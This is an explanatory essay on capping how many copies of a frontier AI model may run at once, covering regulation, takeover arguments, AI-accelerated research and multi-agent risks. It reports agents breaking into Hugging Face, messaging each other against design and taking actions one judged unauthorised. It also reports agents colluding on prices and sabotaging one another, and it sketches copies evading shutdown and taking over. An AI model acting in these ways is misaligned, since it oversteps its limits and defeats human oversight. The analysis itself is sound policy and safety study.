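# Caps on how many copies of a frontier AI model may run at once

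## What it means to cap the running copies of a model

A cap on running copies sets the maximum number of instances of one AI model that may run at the same time. A developer could set a cap for its own model, or a government could set one for developers. The purpose is to limit harms that depend on how many copies run or how many work together. The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable of their day, which come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The idea is new, and little has been written about it. Most rules for frontier AI so far apply instead to the computation used to make a model.

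### Weights, copies and agents

A language model consists of a set of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their count at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated process called training sets the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Leading models learned from around 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

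To offer a model to customers, a company loads the weights onto a group of chips. One loaded set is a replica, and a replica usually works on many requests at once. Each request has its own context, meaning the text the model has read and written so far for that piece of work. A copy, or instance, is one running stream of work with its own context, so thousands of copies can share a much smaller number of replicas. The word "copy" is a little misleading, because starting a new copy usually doesn't involve duplicating the weights, and saving the weights to another disk doesn't create a running copy. The serving system is the hardware and software that accept requests, assign them to replicas and return the output.

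An agent is a model in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back into the context, and the loop repeats, sometimes for hours. An agent team is several agents that work on a shared task and can exchange messages or files. The press tends to call a large team a swarm. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes the OpenAI agents behind a notorious 2026 break-in as many hundreds of independent prompt loops running simultaneously on the same servers. Kilo, a company that makes software for running agents, distinguishes two ways of organising a team. In the older one, a parent agent hands out work to subagents, which work in isolation and report back. In the other, a swarm, the agents share something like a group chat, where each can read what the others have tried.

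Once a developer has paid for training, running another copy costs only chip time, including the memory that holds the copy's context. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the general point in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, that software, unlike hardware, costs almost nothing to reproduce and crosses borders easily.

A company that can train a frontier model can almost always run a large number of copies of it. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its training took 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the computation used for training could instead produce 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or fifty trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion a year, so the same computation would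 keep roughly 32,000 copies busy for a year. The real figure could be several times lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Today, the supply of chips and what customers will pay are the main limits on the number of copies.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

People who call for "limits on AI" may mean any of four rules. The first three examples below use invented numbers, and the fourth is a threshold that Scher and colleagues propose.

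| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap | All copies of a model running at one moment, whoever uses them | At most 200,000 copies of this model may run at any time. |
| Group cap | Copies that may work together or communicate | No more than ten agents may share a task or exchange messages. |
| Per-customer limit | What one account may use | Each account may keep 50 copies running. |
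| Training-compute limit | The computation that goes into making a model | Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. |

A provider can comply with one of these caps while violating the others. If 10,000 customers each run 50 copies, each customer is within the per-customer limit in the table, but together they run 500,000 copies, well over the total cap. If all those copies work alone, the group cap isn't exceeded either.

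The break-in that Newport discusses is the opposite case. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and divided up the tasks among themselves. A total cap of 200,000 would not have affected this. A group cap of ten would have prohibited it but not stopped it in practice, because OpenAI had intended the agents to work individually and they found a way to message one another anyway, according to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). Both kinds of cap need a reliable count, but a group cap also needs control over which agents can communicate with each other, and that can change while they are running.

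Providers already commonly limit each customer's use, usually through rate limits, which cap requests or tokens per minute. A rate limit differs from a limit on copies running at once, since one fast copy can use as many tokens per minute as ten slow ones. Providers usually set rate limits to share scarce capacity among paying customers, and they are willing to let the total across customers rise as more arrive. For rate limits to work as a safety measure, someone would also have to cap that total, or at least know which accounts belong to the same person.

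A training-compute limit differs most from the other three because it governs which models can be trained. A developer that stays under the limit may run a million copies of the finished model, and the owner of a model trained before the limit took effect may make it as widely available as they like.

### From training compute to running models

Governments nonetheless began by regulating training, for decent reasons. Frontier training runs use enough chips and energy for regulators to detect them, as Caputo explains, and "scaling laws" let regulators predict roughly how capable a model will be from the resources used to train it. The burden falls on a few large companies rather than on users. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but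 President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Campaigners took a similar approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft treaty with a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, building on an earlier proposal to ban development above a certain amount of computing resources.

One trigger in the American order came closer to covering running copies. Caputo notes that the order also applied to data centres whose theoretical maximum capacity exceeded 10²⁰ FLOP per second. But this threshold measured how much a data centre could compute, and the order required only reporting and set no cap.

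In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code for frontier AI. All three base their obligations on training compute, and Ansari found none that sets a duty or a limit according to the amount of inference. The sample is small, and only two of the three regimes are still in place. Some duties do continue after training, since a developer whose model crosses the European threshold must evaluate and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the compute threshold treats a model the same whether ten copies are running or ten million.

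This gap matters more because, Ansari argues, training compute no longer determines what a model can do. Developers get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers and running it in agent loops. A capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and Ansari does not measure how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. But it is hard to dispute that one can partly replace the other, so a regulator who watches only training will miss some of the most capable systems.

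Proposals to limit inference are recent. Aguirre's essay, the earliest of those discussed here, proposes a hard cap on training compute and a cap on how fast an AI system may compute while running. He aims to prevent runaway superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. What he calls a "system" can include several connected neural networks, so his limit is more like a group cap than a total cap, though it applies to operations per second rather than the number of copies. He also describes chips that can connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would limit the size of any cluster able to communicate.

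In late September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, called for large swarms of agents to be outlawed. He argues that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". His proposal, made in a blog post, is almost purely a group cap. He does not define a swarm, say who would count the agents, or address the many companies that already run dozens of them. Still, he states a possible purpose for a cap more clearly than most of the formal literature does.

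The most developed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), deliberately sets no limit on running copies. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate ban on post-training, the further training that refines a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP. Chips in clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip) would have to be kept in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. The reasoning is that if governments stop dangerous models from being made, they need not police how anyone runs the safe ones. Scher and colleagues also warn that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures".

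They add, however, that governance must cover inference as well as training if someone has already trained a system that could cause catastrophe through inference. Much of the case for a cap on copies depends on whether such a system exists or soon will. The Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe, and one technology commentator whom Wright quotes called the present situation "fairly benign". But the break-in showed that an existing model can do harm at a scale its developer never planned, and a training threshold cannot fix that problem once the model has been trained.

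### Whether anyone caps copies now

As of early December 2026, no known law limits how many copies of a model may run at once. The closest U.S. proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The bill would apply to companies that offer very expensive models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider graduated responses to credible risk, including limiting a model's inference rate or compute.

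A throttle of that kind could work as a temporary cap, but the bill sets no permanent limit, so in normal times a company could run as many copies as it wanted. The bill had not passed Congress as of late November, and Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress sits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A second bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes that bill without mentioning any limit on how many agents may run.

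*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) recounts that six AI and chip companies have promised the White House to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out four options for pacing a frontier laboratory, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: a pause on improving frontier capabilities, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a delay before a laboratory may use its newest models for its own research, and a ceiling on risk. Neither the companies' promise nor any of the four options caps the number of copies. The pause could increase that number, because all of the laboratory's compute would go to serving customers while it lasted. Someone worried about better models may accept more copies in exchange for the pause, but someone worried about the number of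 agents at work should not.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds at which stronger security and deployment controls begin, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The paper criticizes such frameworks for barely addressing who may obtain the capability. Anthropic has also told investors that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace. Limited availability probably keeps the number of copies down for a while, but only as a side effect. A company might well have a fixed internal cap that it does not publish, so the evidence on laboratories is weaker than the evidence on laws.

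Anyone writing the first such rule needs to decide which harm the cap should prevent, because that determines whether to limit all copies or only those that work together. They then need to choose a unit, which could be copies, tokens or chips, before they can set a meaningful number. After that, they need to decide what mechanism will refuse the next copy, what evidence would satisfy an outside inspector, and how to deal with people who split their work across accounts or run the weights elsewhere.

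## Harms that grow with the total number of copies

A total cap can help only against a harm that gets worse as more copies run. The total matters a great deal if a criminal needs a separate copy to defraud each victim, but hardly at all if one copy teaches one person to make a weapon. A useful test is to ask how a harm would change if the number of copies fell a hundredfold. The main harms that a total cap might reduce are a takeover by a very large population of AIs, AI research that moves too fast for people to oversee, and large-scale misuse.

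### How many copies could run

In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it (cited in Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*). The worked example in the previous section gave only 32,000, but it assumed a fairly small training run, and the number rises with the size of the run. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, training takes a hundred times as much computation, but producing each token takes only ten times as much. The chips that trained the larger model can therefore run ten times as many copies.

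*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many AI agents could run worldwide. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many top-end Nvidia chips manufacturers could make, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

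A 168-hour week contains 4.2 forty-hour weeks, so the range for the best models is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. No single laboratory will have all the chips, and some chips will reach data centres late. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips could run 3 million to 17 million agents if it used them for nothing else.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional leading laboratory that runs 200,000 copies of a coding model in March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. When each copy is that fast, the number of copies is a poor guide to how much work they do.

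Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, Ord points out, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A cap set above what the chips can support would therefore have no effect until supply reached it.

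### A population large enough to take over

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat people by outnumbering them, even if the AIs were no smarter.

1. Someone builds an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do from a computer, and copies of it coordinate to overthrow humanity.
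2. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so its developer can immediately run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use hardware more efficiently, so their number climbs into the billions.
4. People can't reliably switch them off.
5. A population with human-like skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could defeat it.

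Karnofsky deliberately doesn't explain why the copies would want this, and asks the reader to suppose that they do "for some weird reason." That is a lot to assume, and anyone who thinks copies of a well-trained model would refuse to join in can reject the argument at this premise. He also argues that rival companies' AIs would not keep one another in check if AIs in general had different goals from humans and were willing to work together, because the balance of power that matters would then be between AIs and people.

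The second premise rests on a calculation in which Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

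The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Compared with the earlier example of 32,000 copies, Karnofsky's training run is 100,000 times larger, yet each copy needs only ten times as much computing power to run. If model size and training text grew in step, as in the tenfold example above, each copy would need about 300 times as much, and the developer could run about ten million copies. Ten million tireless workers would still be an enormous force, but far smaller than humanity. However, Karnofsky was imagining a date around 2036, and Li and Bye estimate that chips made by the end of 2027 could run tens of millions of agents worldwide. The hardware is therefore ahead of his schedule, although today's agents fall well short of his first premise.

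Karnofsky suggests that AIs could avoid being switched off by recruiting people through persuasion, threats or honest bargains, and having those people rent servers and property in their own names. Or the AIs could exploit security holes in a company's systems so that they seemed to be doing their jobs while they used the servers for something else. He presents these scenarios as sketches. They become more plausible as the number of copies grows, because a company can't closely monitor millions of agents.

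A cap would act on the second and third premises. If no developer could run more than 200,000 copies, nobody would start with several hundred million, and money the copies earned couldn't legally be used to run more than that limit. The cap would have to cover every capable model, since ten models with 200,000 copies each would total two million copies. It would also have to account for speed, because a copy that works thirty times as fast as a person does the work of thirty people.

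The best objection to relying on a cap comes from Karnofsky's own appendix, which concludes that human-level AI would remain dangerous even if the world deliberately kept it to a tiny share of the available computing power. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some people and earn the money to rent more servers, with little competition for the space. A cap makes an escape less likely because fewer copies are running. But it doesn't reduce the computing power an escaped copy could use, and may increase it by leaving chips idle. Once a copy runs without its owner's permission, the owner's cap no longer applies to it. A cap therefore protects fairly well against a population that people build up on purpose and then lose control of, but poorly against one that grows by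 copying itself without permission.

### Faster AI research

The second worry is that developers will use large numbers of copies for AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. If that happens fast enough, safety research and government may not keep up.

In the simplest model of the effect, research output grows as Nᵖ, where N is the number of copies and p is a constant below 1. Each additional copy adds less than the one before because copies duplicate one another's work. If p is 0.5, a hundred times as many copies produce only ten times as much research, so a hundredfold cut in copies slows this input to research tenfold.

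The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated p for teams of agents. Economists who study groups of human researchers call the same quantity the "stepping on toes" parameter. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Ord's finding that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as much, which puts p between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one of Ord's examples, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, so each of the four used about half as many as the single agent and the team could finish in about half the time. If the same range held for a whole laboratory, a hundredfold cut in copies would slow the work by a factor of 9 to 25. It may not hold, because Ord's estimate is for agents on a shared task and a laboratory has many tasks.

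Some research can't be split up at all. A team may have to wait weeks for a training run to finish before it knows what to try next. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, covers this case. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N copies share the rest equally, the speed-up over one copy is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N).

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies give a speed-up of 5.3, a hundred give 9.2 and ten thousand give 9.99. The speed-up never reaches ten, however many copies run. A cap would therefore do little to slow the laboratory unless it left few copies running. Cutting from ten thousand copies to a hundred would lower its speed by only 8%. Under the Nᵖ model, by contrast, a hundredfold cut reduces speed by the same factor whatever the starting number.

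The need for chips to test research ideas weakens the effect further. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress grows as the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of the chips available for experiments. With p at 0.5, a hundredfold cut in copies reduces labour tenfold, which slows progress by √10, or about 3.2 times. But copies and experiments can use the same chips. If the copies had been using half of them, the cap would nearly double the supply for experiments and speed progress up by a factor of about 1.4. Progress would then be only about 2.2 times slower than without the cap. A regulator who wanted to slow it more would need to limit research compute too.

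There is some evidence for this bottleneck. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Fitting a power law to those two numbers gives an exponent of about 0.1. This is only a rough guide to the effect of adding copies, since tokens aren't copies and the experiments may also have got better. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the 200,000 copies similarly speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

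A total cap could still allow that scenario. A cap of 200,000, the invented figure in the previous section, would permit every one of those copies. The developer would still decide who gets the copies, and a developer in a race could cut off customers before it cut its own research. To slow research, the rule would need a separate, lower limit on copies that work on AI development.

### Evidence from the laboratories

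In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined whether this makes progress faster, spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other laboratories' models.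 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as evidence that the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

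OpenAI's models have also been improving faster. The company published a measure of how badly 13 of them predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More chips, better data or better ideas could each produce such a change, so it is weaker evidence about AI researchers than METR's study.

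In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually strong results to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, or the company's view may have changed within weeks.

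None of these figures separates the effect of the number of copies from the effect of their quality. A laboratory could show the same acceleration by running much better copies without running more of them. There is fairly good evidence that AI labour now speeds up research at Anthropic, but almost none on how much slower that research would go with a hundredth of the copies.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

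In an October 2026 post, the futurist and writer Ramez Naam thinks people expect too much from adding more AI agents. He distinguishes speed from intelligence. More agents can finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He finds that the gains measured in experiments are far lower than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems without a breakthrough in how agents divide them up. He admits that the data are thin and says he will revise his view as more come in.

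The strongest case against Naam predates his post by two weeks. Ord agrees that the main reason to use a team of agents is speed. But he had hoped to find a lower value of p, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, and "that appears to not be the case", as Clark quotes him. For anyone worried about the pace of research, that speed is the problem, because a laboratory that makes ten years of ordinary improvements in one year has moved faster than its overseers can keep up with, whether or not any single step needed a genius. METR's findings fit this view better than Naam's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that it observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

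Google's *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) makes the bolder claim that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. It relies mainly on analogies with multicellular life and human culture, which don't show how many agents would be needed. The best single piece of evidence for the claim may be OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The economist Noah Smith, who introduces Naam's post, notes that many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents. This one success doesn't settle the matter, because fewer agents with more time might have found the same proof.

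Naam is probably right that adding copies alone won't produce deep new ideas nearly as fast as assumed in some models. His opponents have the stronger argument about speed, which matters more for a cap. Naam's view should also discourage supporters of a cap, because if the last 90% of copies add almost nothing, removing them would barely slow progress.

Simulations can also help estimate where the gains run out. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a research task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step takes 1 unit of resources in the first layer and 10 in the last. About five in six variants near the start improve on the version they came from, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer. Chai fitted several of the settings to two real searches by AI systems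 for better training recipes, one for language models and one for image models. The best recipe tends to lie about 94% of the way down the network.

These assumptions alone imply a ceiling on the speedup from adding agents. One path from the first layer to the last takes about 94 units, and adding agents cannot shorten it. All the steps together take around 3,000 units, so an unlimited team can finish the network only about 32 times faster than one agent. Real research may be more or less sequential than the two searches, and the simulated agents all work at about the same pace. The figure is still useful as a limit for one task. A laboratory with a thousand tasks worth doing could keep tens of thousands of agents busy before it hit this ceiling on all of them, though it would probably run short of chips for experiments first.

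### Misuse at scale

Some misuse requires separate work for each victim. A fraudster holding long, personal conversations needs a copy for each target, and an intruder who must find a different way into each company's network needs a copy for each network. The harm from such misuse grows in proportion to the number of copies until the targets run out, so cutting the attackers' copies a hundredfold would reduce the harm about a hundredfold.

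Other misuse needs only one success. If each attempt has a probability q of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts works is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% for a hundred attempts, 63% for a thousand, and almost 100% for ten thousand. Cutting ten thousand attempts to a thousand therefore leaves a better than even chance of disaster, while cutting them to a hundred helps a lot. But a cap limits only how many copies run at once. An attacker with a hundred copies can still make a thousand attempts by running ten rounds, so the cap only slows the attacker down.

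Attempts can also be cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and once an exploit exists, ordinary software can deliver it to many of them without running more copies of the model.

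Delaying attackers helps in a case like this, because an exploit built from a patch becomes less useful as users install the patch. If a cap slowed attackers by a few weeks, some attacks would come after their targets had installed the patch. But defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, and a total cap would slow them too.

A total cap is also a poor way to stop criminals. A gang that needs 500 copies fits easily under a limit of 200,000. If the limit made copies scarce, their price would rise, and users with the least to gain, such as students and hobbyists, would drop out first, while profitable fraudsters could keep paying. Limits on each customer would work better if attackers couldn't spread their work across accounts. And GLM 5.3's weights are public, so attackers can run it on their own machines, where no provider's cap applies.

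The table assumes a cap far below the number of copies that available chips could run, and one that developers obey.

| Harm | How it grows with copies | What a total cap would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a very large population that people have built up | Rises with the number and speed of AIs relative to people | Reduce it, if the cap covers every capable model |
| Takeover that starts with one escaped copy | Each running copy is another chance of escape, but growth afterwards doesn't depend on the permitted number | Mostly miss it |
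| Very fast AI research | As Nᵖ, with p perhaps 0.5 to 0.7, and less where sequential work or scarce chips hold research back | Delay it, by much less than the cut in copies, and hardly at all if the developer favours its own research |
| Misuse that takes work for each victim | Roughly in proportion | Reduce it only if the cap reaches the attackers' own copies |
| Misuse that needs one success | As 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which soon levels off | Delay it, and miss it where attackers need few copies |

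## Harms that come from copies working together

Other harms depend more on contact between copies than on their total number. For example, a mistake can spread from one copy to the next, or a team of copies can carry out an attack too big for a single copy. A group cap is meant to address these harms.

The number of possible contacts between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs and 1,200 agents make 719,400. Splitting the 1,200 into 120 separate groups of ten would leave 5,400 pairs, less than 1% of the original total.

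*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts multi-agent failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and selection pressures. Group size isn't one of the seven, but it affects several of them.

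### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one model share their weights, so in similar situations they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes one copy a poor check on another. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three miss the flaw one time in a thousand. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all copies share. All three then miss the flaw about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often, and adding a hundred more copies would barely lower that rate.

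Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which Claude models acted alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code, which did little damage. In a more harmful case, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This behaviour could have been harmless if only one agent had done it.

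These agents had almost identical instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different histories and developers. The experiments used only Claude models, so they did not measure how much of the agreement would disappear in a group of mixed models.

The same problem could affect a model's aims. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that when something in its context leads one copy to misbehave, other copies that encounter it are likely to misbehave too. Anderson therefore wants developers to use a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family.

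A group cap does little about shared weaknesses, because copies can make the same mistake without any contact with one another. Ten thousand copies at ten thousand companies could all misread the same web page on the same morning. A total cap would reduce the number of copies making the mistake, and using a mix of models would probably help more.

### Mistakes and aims that spread

Agents that work together can also end up with the same error because one passes it to the others. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking up a bad idea by itself, and the idea then spreads to every agent in its group. If 1,200 agents work alone, about one of them will have the idea on average. If they work in groups of ten, about 12 will. If they form a single group, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will. A cap on group size therefore limits how far a bad idea can spread, but it doesn't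 stop an agent from picking one up.

Real agents sometimes follow their peers, but not always. In July 2026, agents in internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face and also reached OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents adopted goals from one another. One paused over an action it thought was unauthorised, then took it after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. Davenport reports that 700 of the 1,200 agents went on to the break-in.

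It's hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the group unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task, so its peers may only have given it an excuse. He also reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents and found that the spread is currently easy to reduce. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a form of this spread that works through hidden associations in text, and Anderson thinks it would be much harder to filter.

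Anderson also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with a big goal has more reason to recruit others, and its goal is then more likely to spread. The July group fits this only in part. Its agents mostly sought out other agents after getting stuck, but the group never pursued much more than the answers to its tests.

How a team is organised also affects what happens to mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and gave each team the same computing budget as the single agent.

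| Team structure | Who communicates | Error amplification (single agent = 1) | Extra tokens compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; software joins the outputs together | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent with each worker, and some workers with one another | 5.1 | 515% |
| Centralised | A lead agent with each worker | 4.4 | 285% |

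The amplification figures are estimates, based on records of the tokens used, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 doesn't mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Teams generally failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams, for example, succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for one agent.

Still, the agents that couldn't communicate did worst. Nobody compared their outputs, so every mistake went straight into the final answer, whereas a lead agent could catch some. Enforcing a group cap by isolating agents may therefore remove useful checking along with the contagion.

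### Collusion and conflict in small groups

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

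A group cap of ten would permit all of these cartels. Removing the private channel didn't prevent them either, because sellers in a market must be able to see prices.

Conflict doesn't require a large group either. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. The number of copies was always three, but the outcome depended heavily on the model. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

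### What a group can do that one copy cannot

Division of labour is the main reason to build agent teams, and it can also make a harmful team more capable. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 difficult mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that explored several approaches and had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. The sample is small, and the last two results differ by only five problems. But the team of four was well within any proposed group cap and still did much better than agents working alone.

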